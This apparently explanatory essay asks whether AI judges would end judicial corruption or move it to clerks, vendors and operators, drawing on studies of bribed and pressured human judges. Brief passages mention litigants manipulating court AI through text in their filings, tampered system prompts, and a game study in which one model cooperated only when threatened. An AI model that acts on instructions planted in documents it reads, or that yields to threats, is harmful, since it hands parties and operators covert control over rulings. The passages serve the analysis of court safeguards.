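# Whether AI judges would end judicial corruption or move it elsewhere

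## Judicial corruption, and what handing decisions to AI means

Judicial corruption is the abuse of a court's power for private or political gain. For example, a judge might take money to acquit, a clerk might lose a file for a fee, or a minister might let a court know how a case should end. Courts in China, Brazil and several other countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise case files and draft rulings, and some scholars would let it decide simple disputes on its own. Adjudication, which means deciding a dispute or charge by applying law to the facts in a case file, would then pass partly or wholly from a person to a program. People disagree about whether that would end judicial corruption or move it elsewhere.

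One reason to hope that AI judges would end corruption is that nobody can bribe a machine, which has no salary, no career to protect and no family to threaten. In *Judge Dread*, an essay on the website of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, Grieman grants that AI has no human motive to lie or confuse. But she considers the belief that it is therefore neutral one of the more worrying reasons for its appeal to courts, because so much depends on how people make, train, test and use it.

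Sceptics reply that people who would bribe a judge would bribe someone else instead. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, argues that most court AI is closed commercial software, which its owners can secretly alter when they dislike the results. Sabra, in *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*, warns that judges who rely on a tool's recommendations may end up merely supervising it, shifting their authority to the private companies that design and control it.

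An AI judge (a system that decides cases, or drafts decisions that a human normally adopts) might be impossible to bribe, but corruption could still move to other people in and around the court. The open questions are how much would move, to whom, and whether it would be easier or harder to get away with there.

### Bribery, capture and relocation

Bribery means giving a decision-maker something of value in exchange for a particular decision or favour, as when a landlord pays a judge €2,000 to evict a tenant. Capture is lasting influence by a government, company or group that sways many decisions in its favour without a payment for each, as when a ruling party controls judges' promotions and its ministries almost never lose in court. Relocation is corruption that moves from one point in the system to another after a reform. For example, a court has a computer assign judges to cases, and the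 bribes that used to go to the court's president now go to the technician who runs the program. These examples are invented, but the studies of corrupt judges discussed in the next section contain many real ones.

Bribery influences decision-makers by offering them something they want, but they can also be captured through what they depend on. The case for an incorruptible AI looks weaker against this kind of capture, because a program depends on its owner for everything, including whether it runs at all. Sabra relays a warning from Sir Robert Buckland, a former British justice minister, that where courts are weak, people could exploit AI for political ends while claiming it was impartial.

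### The stages of a case

Suppose a plasterer sues a hotel company over an unpaid €30,000 bill. He files his claim at the court registry, where a clerk could reject the papers over a trivial flaw, lose them, or stamp them with a date after the deadline.

The court must then assign the case to a judge. In some courts the president or a senior clerk does this, and in others case-assignment software does it, usually at random within set rules. A hotel company that already has a friendly judge needs to corrupt only this step, by paying the president, the clerk or whoever administers the software. The judge doesn't have to know about the payment.

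Building the record takes longest and involves the most people. In a dispute over cracked plaster, for example, witnesses testify, a surveyor writes an expert report, an interpreter translates, a stenographer takes down the testimony, and a clerk keeps the file, from which a page can go missing. In a criminal case, police and prosecutors help build the record too. A bribe to any of these people can change the facts the court rules on.

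At the decision stage, the obvious target for a bribe is the judge, or enough members of a panel to make a majority. A less obvious target is the assistant who writes the first draft of the decision. On appeal, the company could try to bribe the higher judges, the staff who screen appeals, or the plasterer's own lawyer, who might be paid to miss the deadline.

Replacing the judge with an AI changes one of these stages and leaves most of those people in their roles. An honest judge given a false survey report may well rule for the hotel, and so may an AI that no one has tampered with.

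Courts also use AI for work other than deciding cases. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) divides court AI into tools for core judicial functions such as research and drafting, tools for court management such as routing cases, and tools for dealing with the public. Tools now exist for nearly every stage of the court process. Sabra reports that Singapore's small claims tribunal has one that guides people through filing. Brazil's Federal Supreme Court uses another, Victor, to identify which cases qualify for its review. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), Estonian courts transcribe hearings with Salme, a speech-recognition program with a reported accuracy of about 92%, and clerks correct the text afterwards. Each tool takes over work from someone a litigant might have bribed, but the people who run the tool might be bribed instead.

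### How a language model becomes a court tool

Most of the newer court tools run on language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting a probable next word. The developer, the company that trains the model, runs an enormous quantity of text through it and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes a rule about plasterers and hotels, and nobody can tell from the weights how such a case would come out. The developer's engineers and managers have direct access at this stage, and anyone whose writing ends up in the training text has a little indirect influence.

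The next step is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as court decisions. The model's developer, the vendor that sells the court a product built on the model, or the court's own staff may do this. Whoever picks the examples decides which past rulings the model will imitate. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private dispute settlement in the United States, fine-tuned its tool on past rulings. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes how the association trained the tool on its own construction awards (arbitrators' rulings) and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

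The operator, who runs the system for the court, then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any case file. These might specify which country's law to apply, what order to take the issues in and how to treat a missing document. A system prompt is ordinary prose, and a person with the right password can change it in a minute. The change affects every case until someone notices it.

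Deployment means putting the model on servers and connecting it to the court's files, often along with a searchable store of earlier judgments. This gives access to technicians, the company that hosts the servers and whoever maintains the store. The parties also have access, because the model reads what they file. Litigants have always been able to reach a judge through their filings, but a language model can mistake a sentence in a party's brief for an order from the court's president, which a human judge would not do.

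Each update raises all of these issues again. When the developer releases a new version and the vendor installs it, the court has a model with different weights, and perhaps different fine-tuning and a rewritten system prompt. The court may learn little about the new version from tests it ran on the old one.

Who fills these roles, and so whom a briber would target, varies a good deal from place to place. The American Arbitration Association worked with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, in southern China, worked with the company ModelBest on a model trained on two trillion Chinese characters of legal text. Brazilian courts build their own generative systems, which keeps outside vendors less involved but gives the courts'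 own technical staff more influence to sell.

### Summarising, drafting, deciding

The more a court delegates to an AI tool, the more harm a corrupted tool could do. In the most limited arrangement, the AI summarises the file and a human decides. This will often be harmless, but a judge with a 300-page file may never read a page that the summary left out.

In the next arrangement, the AI drafts and a human signs, but whether the human decides before or after the AI drafts matters more than the signature. In Shenzhen, according to Sabra, the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the system writes reasoning to support it, and the judge then reviews and refines the text. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, its AI first analyses the key issues and drafts a proposed award, which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises if necessary, and issues. Both count as keeping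 a human in charge. But someone trying to fix a result in Shenzhen would still, for the most part, have to influence the judge, whereas a tampered draft award would already contain the fixed result when the arbitrator received it.

The parties could not easily catch such a draft, because they check the AI's summaries of their own submissions but do not see its analysis of the key issues or the proposed award. The remaining check is the arbitrator, whom the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiency.

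Grieman expects people to distrust AI drafts at first, then check them less and less carefully as the tool proves helpful. A UNESCO survey of judges that Sabra cites is more reassuring, since only 6% reported using AI output without verifying it. But few judges would admit to this, so the true figure may well be higher.

Courts have begun to consider when an arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award has not really decided the case. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first case to seek a ruling on whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role. A Canadian decision has since set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring errors such as invented citations.

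In the fullest form of delegation, the AI decides the case and its ruling stands unless someone appeals. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Robot Judges?* describes one such scholarly proposal, in which one system sorts cases into easy and hard, an AI judge decides the easy ones, and the loser may appeal to a human. The sorting needs as much scrutiny as the judging, because anyone who could get a case classed as easy would have much the same power as a clerk who picks the judge. The right to appeal protects only people who use it, and someone who has lost €300 may not bother.

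### Courts and arbitrators in late 2026

Courts use AI almost entirely for summarising or drafting. Shenzhen's court has used its system on civil and commercial cases since June 2024, and Sabra calls it the first court to build a large language model into judicial reasoning systematically.

Brazil has the world's highest rate of litigation, according to Ferrari and colleagues. Its courts' rules forbid some uses of AI, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others that they class as high-risk. Sabra's list of Brazilian tools includes SIGMA, which suggests models and templates for rulings, and Sócrates, which examines appeals to the Superior Court of Justice and proposes accepting or rejecting them. Some litigants have already tried to manipulate Brazilian court tools through their filings.

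The American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes in which both sides opt in and argue on documents alone. It advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Those figures deserve some caution because the association was already quoting them from early testing in October 2025, and as of March 2026 the tool had not yet issued its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association expects to eventually extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, Bloomberg Government reports. In those disputes, one side is usually much richer than the other.

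AI also enters courts through unofficial use. In the UNESCO survey, 44% of respondents had used AI tools for work, while 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. A judge who pastes a file into a consumer chatbot in effect gives the court a vendor and an operator it never chose.

The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review found no jurisdiction that seems to have handed even one kind of case entirely to AI. Sabra, whose survey covers Asia, Africa and Latin America, also found no fully autonomous system rendering final court decisions. Mystal reports a Chinese government claim that AI adjudicates millions of cases a year. That claim doesn't fit well with the particular Chinese systems Sabra describes, which assist judges by analysing evidence, checking sentencing requirements and drafting. The government's figure probably includes many cases in which a judge had help from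 software.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

People usually cite Estonia as the exception. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for a backlog of small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) spread the story, and later versions have claimed more. Mystal wrote in April 2026 that Estonia "is using AI judges" for small claims, whereas the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review concluded that the system did not seem to have materialised.

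Four years before Mystal wrote, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). It denied that the Estonian public sector had ever had a project to develop an AI judge, or even the ambition. The ministry did plan to automate a much more modest procedure, the order for payment, and later reports very likely garbled this plan.

The procedure covers money claims of up to €8,000, all handled by a single department of one county court. A creditor files electronically and briefly describes the evidence, but need not attach it. The court sends the debtor a proposal to pay, which must warn that the court has not fully verified the claim. The debtor then has 15 days to object, or 30 if the papers went abroad. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* confirms that an objection needs no reasons. If the debtor objects,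 the case goes to ordinary proceedings unless the creditor asked in advance to drop it. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce like a judgment. The debtor can appeal only on narrow grounds, such as that the papers did not arrive in time or that the claim is clearly unjustified.

Since May 31, 2014, Estonia's *Code of Civil Procedure*, published in the official gazette *Riigi Teataja*, has allowed the information system to issue such an order automatically and unsigned, as long as the system also checks automatically that the conditions are met. This was five years before *Wired* wrote about robot judges. In practice, court officials were still carrying out the procedure in 2022, using software that generated the documents. By March 2026, the Blavatnik School of Government described it as semi-automated, with people overseeing jurisdiction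 and the delivery of papers. Under Estonia's plans for its courts up to 2030, judges keep final responsibility even where AI helps with drafting.

A computer in Estonia does produce orders with the force of a judgment, and in large numbers. Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, counted 31,120 payment-order matters reaching the courts in 2025, about a third fewer than the year before. The computer checks whether conditions are met without weighing evidence, which gives a briber nothing to influence. But a dishonest claimant has an obvious way to exploit the procedure, because a debtor who never receives the papers cannot object to them.

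The procedure also lets weak claims through. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the courts stopped using it for payday-loan debts after judges concluded that it did not suit consumer credit. The large number of cases had revealed lenders who ignored the rules on responsible lending. Even for this simple system, the Code makes the Ministry of Justice the legal controller, while the courts only process the data.

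## How human judges are bribed, rewarded and pressured

Unlike an Estonian payment order, most cases need someone to weigh evidence, and a litigant might pay to influence any choice the law leaves to the judge. Both sides have little reason to record a bribe, so researchers must study bribery indirectly. Some collect bribery cases that prosecutors uncovered, which are detailed but probably involve the more careless judges. Others search thousands of rulings for patterns that honest judging would not produce.

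### Why random assignment helps

Suppose Judge A rules for hotels in 70% of their disputes with builders, and Judge B in 50%. Judge A may be taking money, or hotels with strong cases may come before her more often. If a lottery decides who hears each case, then over enough cases both judges receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so the 20-point gap must come mostly from the judges themselves.

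Courts rarely assign cases entirely at random. Tax disputes go to judges who specialise in tax, and judges on holiday get no cases. Researchers therefore compare each judge only with colleagues who could have been assigned the same case in the same month, an approach they call conditional random assignment. The method fails if litigants can steer cases to a favourite judge.

Even when cases are assigned to judges by a perfect lottery, the lottery can't explain why Judge A rules differently from Judge B. One of them may sincerely believe that builders overcharge. To show corruption, researchers also need either evidence about the judge, such as unexplained wealth, or a change in what the judge stands to gain.

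### Bribes in Moscow's commercial courts

Szakonyi and Gans-Morse (2024), in *Corruption and Property Rights*, used judges' cars to look for unexplained wealth. Russian judges must declare their family's income, property and vehicles every year. The researchers compared the declarations of 366 commercial court judges in and around Moscow with luxury car ownership records, some of which had been leaked. They flagged any judge who had left a luxury car off the declaration, or whose family's cars were worth on average more than twice the family's annual income. They found 42 suspect judges, or 11.5%.

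The 366 judges heard about two million cases filed between 2011 and 2018, but the evidence of corruption comes from a small fraction of those cases. The main comparison covers 109,797 disputes between private firms and government agencies. The flagged judges ruled much like their colleagues in these disputes overall, but differed in the 3,923 worth more than $1 million. Firms normally won about half of their larger cases, and a flagged judge raised their chances by about 9 percentage points. This fits the idea that a judge with a decent salary will not risk losing it for a small bribe.

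Firms with a poor reputation, for example because they shared an address with at least 30 other companies or appeared on an official list of dishonest suppliers, gained about 7 points more than other firms. Sole traders and wholly state-owned companies gained nothing. If the flagged judges had merely been protecting business from a predatory state, sole traders would probably have gained too.

A bribe probably improves a firm's chances by much more than 9 points. Most of these judges heard several thousand cases a year, and even a very corrupt judge could have sold only a few rulings, so the 9-point average mixes those with many ordinary ones.

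The study's weak point is its measure of corruption. A research assistant found ten judges on these two courts who had faced official investigation or prosecution for corruption, and the percentages in the draft imply that only two of them were among the 42. If the supposedly cleaner group contains many corrupt judges, the true gap is larger than the researchers found. But some flagged judges may be honest people with inherited money. The work is also a preliminary draft, and the researchers chose the $1 million cut-off after seeing where the effect appeared, though they report similar results with other cut-offs.

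Any study of who wins would miss some corruption. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse relay Russian lawyers' accounts of judges who work out which side ought to win and then ask that side for money. The ruling is correct, so it looks the same as an honest one.

### When a judge's threat is believable

*Contracting in the Presence of Judicial Agency* (Bond, 2009) distinguishes extortion, which is charging a party for a ruling it deserves anyway, from bribe-taking, which is selling a party a better ruling than it deserves. Bond's model explains why a judge often cannot extort unless he might also take bribes.

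Suppose the plasterer is in the right in his €30,000 claim against the hotel, but the judge tells him that he will lose unless he pays €3,000. If the hotel has offered nothing, ruling for the hotel would bring the judge no money and expose him to gossip, an appeal and perhaps an investigation, so the plasterer can treat the threat as a bluff and refuse to pay. If the hotel has offered €5,000, the judge has a reason to carry out the threat, which gives the plasterer a reason to pay.

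Bond treats the contest as an auction in which each side pays the judge whatever it likes, and he keeps both payments and favours whoever paid more. But ruling wrongly is risky and troubles his conscience, so if the two sides pay roughly the same amount, he rules correctly. Punishing the plasterer for paying could therefore make matters worse, because it would weaken the honest side in a contest that the dishonest side had started. Bond concludes that in many circumstances the law should not punish people who pay only to avoid an unfair ruling.

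The argument assumes that the judge can't commit himself to carrying out a threat. Bond notes that if he could, he would extort money from the deserving side even without a rival offer. A judge who sees the same lawyers every week might come close to such a commitment by ruling wrongly against the first few who refuse to pay. He could also threaten delay, which would do him almost no harm. *Corruption in Our Courts* (Pahis 2009) describes an American judge who threatened to dismiss and delay the future cases of a client of his old law firm. The threat didn't depend on a bribe from the other side, but it failed because the lawyers he approached recorded him and went to the authorities.

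Corrupt courts also harm people who never go to court. In Bond's model, large contract penalties attract large bribes, which tempt more judges. The penalties then deter breach less, so the parties need still larger ones, which attract still larger bribes. Past a certain point, the parties are better off not signing the contract.

### Which American cases come to light

Pahis collected 20 investigations from 1967 to 2000 that together caught 38 American judges taking bribes. The bribes varied widely in value. One judge dismissed a traffic charge for a bag of ice, while another agreed to reverse an $845,000 forfeiture order for $150,000. Bribes could also be small relative to the sums at stake, as when one judge received $20,500 in connection with settlements worth $7 million.

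At least 29 of the 38 judges had behaved corruptly before the act that exposed them. Half of the 20 investigations began because prosecutors could offer an informant something, usually a lighter sentence. In six, a criminal defendant or his agent made a corrupt arrangement with the judge and then reported it. At least two of those reports were made because the sentence was heavier than the one the defendant had paid for. Judicial conduct commissions, the state bodies that investigate judges, started only two of the investigations.

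Pahis argues that this makes bribery harder to detect in civil cases. A defendant facing prison can inform on the judge in exchange for his freedom, whereas a company that has bought a favourable settlement has nothing to gain by confessing. The reasoning is persuasive, but the numbers add little support. Pahis counted 70 corrupt decisions in criminal cases and 38 in civil ones. If these decisions had matched the mix of cases in state courts, about 49 of the 108 would have been civil. The shortfall is only about 11 decisions, and just five judges took bribes in civil cases, three of them on the same court and from the same briber.

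Large conspiracies collapsed once investigators infiltrated them, because corrupt judges testified against one another in exchange for leniency. But infiltration took a long time. Operation Greylord, a federal investigation of the courts in Cook County, Chicago, convicted 15 judges and 50 lawyers. It began only when a disillusioned judge approached the FBI, more than ten years after the scheme started. The lead prosecutor said he knew of no lawyer who had volunteered a complaint.

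All 38 judges sat in trial courts. Buying an appeal usually means bribing two judges out of three, which costs more and creates another potential witness. This may well protect appeal courts, but so few of the country's judges sit on them that a sample of 38 could easily miss corruption there.

### Clerks, bailiffs and police

Judges often take bribes through other people. At least 15 of the judges Pahis studied used go-betweens, including clerks, bailiffs, police officers and bail bondsmen. In the Greylord courts, lawyers paid judges for permission to look for clients in the courthouse. Clerks steered defendants without a lawyer to the lawyers who had paid, and the judges took a share of the fees. Police officers carried bribes in traffic cases and sometimes kept part of the money in return for changing their testimony. The changed testimony gave the judge a respectable reason to dismiss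 the charge.

Small bribes can add up to a large sum. One Greylord judge accounts for more than 2,500 of the traffic bribes that Pahis counted, and prosecutors charged him with making over $100,000 in ten years from fixing tickets.

Surveys give a rough idea of how common small bribes are, but the available figures are old and do not separate bribes to clerks from bribes to judges. In a 2007 survey by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, 2% of people in the United States and Canada who had dealt with the courts in the past year said they had paid a bribe. Pahis calculates that this would mean over a million bribes a year in the United States, including payments to police, prosecutors and jurors. Because the percentage is so low, a few respondents who misunderstood the question could account for much of it.

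Surveys of firms suggest much higher rates elsewhere. Bond cites World Bank research from 2000 covering 22 countries moving away from communism. On average, 18% of firms said the buying of court decisions significantly affected them. In Azerbaijan, the figure was 44% for criminal courts and 40% for commercial ones. The firms were describing corruption around them and had not necessarily paid anyone themselves. None of these numbers reliably describes the same courts in 2026.

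### Paid work on the side

A litigant can also reward a judge legally. Until Italy banned the practice, judges of the Council of State, its highest administrative court, could earn money by presiding over private arbitrations. The parties' lawyers, whose firms also appeared before these judges in court, had a large say in who got this work. One judge earned three and a half times his salary from it in 1992.

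In *Judges, Out-of-Court Rewards, and In-Court Behavior*, Dalla Pellegrina, Garoupa and Grajzl examined 710 of the court's decisions in cases involving large law firms, from June 2006 to May 2014. Panel members' votes are secret, so they classified each case by its presiding judge. Nine of the 16 presiding judges had received permission to arbitrate since 2000, and one of them had earned €2.7 million from arbitration.

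The government proposed a ban in May 2010, and parliament enacted it in 2012. The researchers compared how often the large firms won before and after the proposal. Their simplest estimates imply these win rates:

| Presiding judge | Before the proposal | After it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked as an arbitrator | 65.0% | 47.8% | −17.2 |
| Had not | 35.1% | 51.3% | +16.2 |

The second row indicates what would have happened to the large firms anyway, assuming both groups of judges would otherwise have followed the same trend. Subtracting the second row's change from the first row's gives a fall of 33.4 points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally.

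The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. Almost half of it comes from large firms doing better before judges who had never arbitrated, and it is hard to see why the ban would have caused that. The estimate shrank to 16.5 points when the researchers allowed for the area of law, while another version gave 60.8. Because there were so few presiding judges, the simplest estimate is compatible with anything from under 10 points to about 60. But the effect had the same sign in every version and remained when the researchers left out each judge in turn.

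Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also asked whether the judges were repaying firms for past work or seeking more, and they favour repayment. Retired judges could still arbitrate under the ban, so judges hoping for work in retirement still had reason to please the firms, yet the favouritism faded. Judges who had recently ruled for large firms also had no clearly better chance of an appointment the following year. This second test is weak, because the estimate was in the direction expected if judges were seeking work but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

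In American states that elect their judges, a litigant can fund a judge's campaign instead of paying a bribe. Bond cites *Caperton v. Massey*. In 2004, while Massey was appealing a $50 million judgment, the company's chief executive put $3 million into the election campaign of a judge who later ruled in its favour, and nobody had to show that the judge had promised anything.

### Jobs after retirement

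A government can offer a judge a job after retirement. India's Supreme Court has chosen its own members since the 1990s, so ministers have little control over who joins it, but they have more control over what justices do after they leave. Justices must retire at 65 and may not then practise law in any Indian court. The national government is the largest employer of retired justices, and the posts it offers carry prestige and influence over policy.

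*Jobs for Justice(s)* (Aney, Dam and Ko, 2021) uses the court's cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014 to test whether the prospect of such a post changes rulings, or whether governments simply hire judges who already agree with them. It compares justices by how long before an election they retire. A justice who retires three years before an election can expect the present government to be around to reward him, while one who retires three months before it cannot, because the government may lose before it offers him anything. Justices can't choose this timing, because their birthdays determine when they must retire, and every government in this period served its full term.

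The timing of a justice's retirement should matter only in cases the government cares about. The researchers measured how much more often the government won important cases than unimportant ones, and compared this gap between justices who retired well before an election and those who retired just before one. If important cases are simply easier for the government to win, the gap should be the same for both groups. A computer assigned the cases at random, so the government could not send the important ones to justices who wanted jobs.

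Justices with a realistic chance of a reward were more likely to rule for the government. In an earlier draft, Aney, Dam and Ko (2017) attribute the effect to justices who wrote the judgments rather than those who only sat on the bench. Justices who wrote favourable judgments were also more likely to get a prestigious post.

The evidence that governments reward judges who rule for them is weaker than the evidence that judges respond to the prospect of a reward, because a government might pick the same people for their ability or their opinions. The researchers also had to leave out benches of three or more, since the chief justice personally chooses their members. This excludes the exceptionally important cases, which a government would presumably most want to win. The statistics cannot identify any particular justice or ruling as corrupt. The justices could have responded without any offer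 from a minister, as long as they could see what had happened to their predecessors.

### Houses, and who appoints the judge

Pakistan's government gave some sitting judges expensive houses, with the prime minister's approval, under a scheme called the Prime Minister's Assistance Package. Mehmood and Ali (2024), in *Judicial Capture*, found that judges who received a house ruled for the government more often and decided fewer cases on their merits, meaning on the substance of the dispute rather than on a technicality. Ruling on a technicality makes it easier to favour the government, because the judge doesn't have to explain why the other side was wrong.

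In a summary of their work, Ali and Mehmood (2024) explain that judges received their houses at different times, so they could compare a judge's rulings before and after the gift with those of judges who had not yet received one. Ali's CV (2025) lists the effects as a 50% rise in pro-government rulings and a 30% fall in decisions on the merits. These are relative changes, so a judge who had ruled for the government in 40 cases out of 100 would do so in 60 after the gift.

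The houses cost the government a total of 0.03% of Pakistan's GDP, while Mehmood and Ali estimate that the rulings let it take additional land worth 0.2% of GDP in a single year.

The main doubt is that officials did not assign the houses by lottery and may have picked judges who were already becoming friendlier. The researchers tracked rulings before and after each gift, which would reveal a shift that began well beforehand, but not one that officials had merely foreseen.

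A government that appoints judges may be able to influence them without giving them anything. *Judiciary's Achilles Heel* (Mehmood, 2018) describes how Pakistan's president selected judges until 2010, when a commission of fellow judges took over. New judges could join only when old ones left, and compulsory retirement set the timing, which let Mehmood separate the reform's effect from other changes in the country. A later draft, *Judicial Independence and Development* (Mehmood, 2020), reports that rulings for the government fell significantly and the quality of decisions improved. The president's appointees may have favored the government out of gratitude, or because they sincerely shared his views. If they shared his views, nobody had corrupted them, but the government had still influenced the court by choosing them.

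### Pressure

Governments can also punish judges. In Japan, judges belong to a national service that moves them between courts. Those who decided against the ruling party got worse postings when they next moved, according to research by Ramseyer and Rasmusen that Aney and colleagues summarise. Aney and colleagues also describe work on Argentina, where judges ruled against the government more often when it looked unlikely to survive. This suggests that judges feared a government only while it could still hurt them.

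Russians have a name for more direct pressure, "telephone justice", in which an official tells the judge how to rule. There is some statistical evidence of political influence on Russia's commercial courts. Lambert-Mogiliansky, Sonin and Zhuravskaya, in *Are Russian Commercial Courts Biased?*, studied bankruptcies after a new law took effect in 1998. Courts put firms into reorganisation more often in regions where the governor was popular or on bad terms with the federal government, even after the researchers accounted for the firms' finances and the quality of the local courts. The study had no random assignment, however, so these regions may have differed in other ways.

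This can be true even though the suspect judges in the Moscow study ruled against the government more often in large cases. An official has time to telephone about only a few cases, which leaves many valuable tax disputes where no senior official takes an interest and a judge is free to sell the ruling. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse accept that telephone justice plays some part, particularly in high-profile cases.

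### The channels of corruption

Some of these channels work through something the judge personally wants or fears:

- **Bribes:** a party pays for a better ruling than it deserves, in money, gifts or loans that the judge never repays.
- **Extortion:** the judge demands payment for a fair or prompt ruling.
- **Outside income:** litigants or their lawyers give the judge paid work, as in Italy.
- **Campaign money:** a litigant helps an elected judge to win office.
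- **Government gifts:** officials give a serving judge something valuable, such as a house in Pakistan.
- **Future jobs:** a judge rules with an eye to a post after retirement, as in India.
- **Punishment:** a judge who displeases the government risks a bad posting or a stalled career.

Others work on the court as an institution, and can succeed even if the judge wants nothing and fears nobody:

- **Selection of judges:** a government fills the court with people who already favour it.
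- **Case assignment:** someone steers the case to a suitable judge.
- **Court staff:** a clerk or bailiff sells access, speed or a missing file.
- **Evidence:** a police officer, witness or expert changes the facts before the judge sees them.

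## Which of these pressures an AI judge would not respond to

The personal pressures all depend on something in the judge's own life, such as a mortgage, a career, a family or old friends among the lawyers. An AI judge has none of these, so most of these pressures should not work on it.

### Money, careers, threats and friends

An AI judge would have no use for the hotel company's €5,000, because it has no bank account and nothing it wants to buy. The legal rewards would not work either. Pakistan's government could not offer it an expensive house to live in, a law firm could not send it lucrative arbitration work, and it would not retire at 65 and need a new job.

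An AI judge would have no reason to extort money either. In Bond's model, a judge's threat is believable only if the other side might pay, and nobody can pay an AI judge. This may be the biggest gain, because extortion can end in a correct ruling, which makes it hard to catch in a human court. Some extortion would probably survive in a cruder form. A clerk could charge the plasterer €3,000 to "arrange" a win the AI was going to give him anyway.

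Career pressure works on judges who think ahead, as India's Supreme Court justices seem to have done. An AI judge would respond to it only if it cared what happened to it after the case and knew how its ruling would affect that. A court has no reason to want either trait in a system that reads a file and writes a ruling.

Threats are harder to rule out. A program has no children to protect, but language models learn from human writing, in which threatened people often give in, and a model may imitate them. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had six models play a workplace game built around contributions to a common pot. xAI's Grok had a cooperation rate of only 16% when left alone and 100% once a manager could punish it, although the punishment had no effect on Grok outside the game. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated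 reliably without a threat.

Grok may have just been playing the game well, since punishment was part of the rules. A threat in a litigant's brief is not part of a court's rules and might have no effect. But a court would need to test that, because the fact that an AI judge has no family to threaten doesn't prove that it would ignore threats.

Friendship and gratitude depend on memory. A human judge builds up favours with the lawyers he sees every week. A court can start its AI judge afresh with each case, so that it knows nothing about how the hotel's lawyer behaved in the last forty. However, the operator has to choose to run it this way, and some vendors may prefer a system that remembers, because memory makes an assistant more useful.

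### Closing the private line and rerunning the case

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh, an American law professor, proposed two ways to keep an AI judge impartial. One is to program it to ignore ex parte contacts (private approaches to the judge by one party), or to give it no input that could receive them. If the AI judge reads only the case file, and both sides can read the same file, the plasterer could see any offer the hotel company made to the judge.

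Volokh thinks a program would probably act on friendship, gratitude or fear of attack only if its designers deliberately built them in, though he admits that AI could turn out to have surprising biases. He worries more about hacking. The court tools of 2026 take more inputs than his sealed judge, and even the shared file can contain text that manipulates the model.

Volokh's other safeguard is testing. Evaluators give the program the same case twice with one irrelevant fact changed, such as a witness's race or sex, and make sure it keeps no data from the first run. If the results differ, they ask the program to explain why, and if the explanation doesn't persuade them, they adjust the program.

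The same method could look for favouritism towards the powerful. Suppose a court makes two copies of the plasterer's file that differ in one sentence. In one copy the hotel company belongs to a family from the next town, and in the other it belongs to the justice minister's brother. Ownership has no bearing on whether the company owes €30,000. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the court runs each copy 200 times:

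| Owner of the hotel company | Runs | Plasterer wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local family | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| The minister's brother | 200 | 120 | 60% |

If ownership made no difference, luck would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 such tests. With only 20 runs of each copy, a 15-point gap would mean very little, because luck would often produce one.

A court could rerun a case file through an AI judge with one fact changed, and isolate the effect of that fact in an afternoon. Nobody can run this test on a human judge, who would recognise the file the second time. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse needed years of Moscow rulings to find a pattern, and even then could not identify which rulings the judges had sold.

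*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* similarly argues that direct discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a human judge, because a transparent algorithm's criteria can be read. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. A language model has no list of criteria to read, so checking it for discrimination requires rerunning cases instead.

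The test can show that a detail affects the ruling only if someone thinks to change that detail. A court that checks whether the AI treats the minister's brother differently may not check the same for the minister's old business partner. Whoever picks the test cases therefore has some power, and a vendor would naturally pick cases that its product handles well. For consumer arbitration, Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group agree in advance on a set of cases and acceptable results. The American Arbitration Association could arrange such an agreement before it extends its AI arbitrator to consumers.

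Volokh asks only that an AI judge be at least as fair as the human judges it would replace. That is a reasonable standard, but to apply it, a court must know how biased its human judges are, and few courts know that.

### The "Judge AI" experiment

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a language model, using a case that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 American federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal based on a real prosecution at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be guilty without having specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

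Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant's character and the precedent, an earlier decision on the same legal question. The defendant was either a remorseful man who worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent either supported the conviction or pointed towards overturning it. Judges should give weight to the precedent, although it did not bind them. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, though one could argue that remorse is some evidence of what he had intended. Each judge decided one of the four versions. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with law students, and Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-4o.

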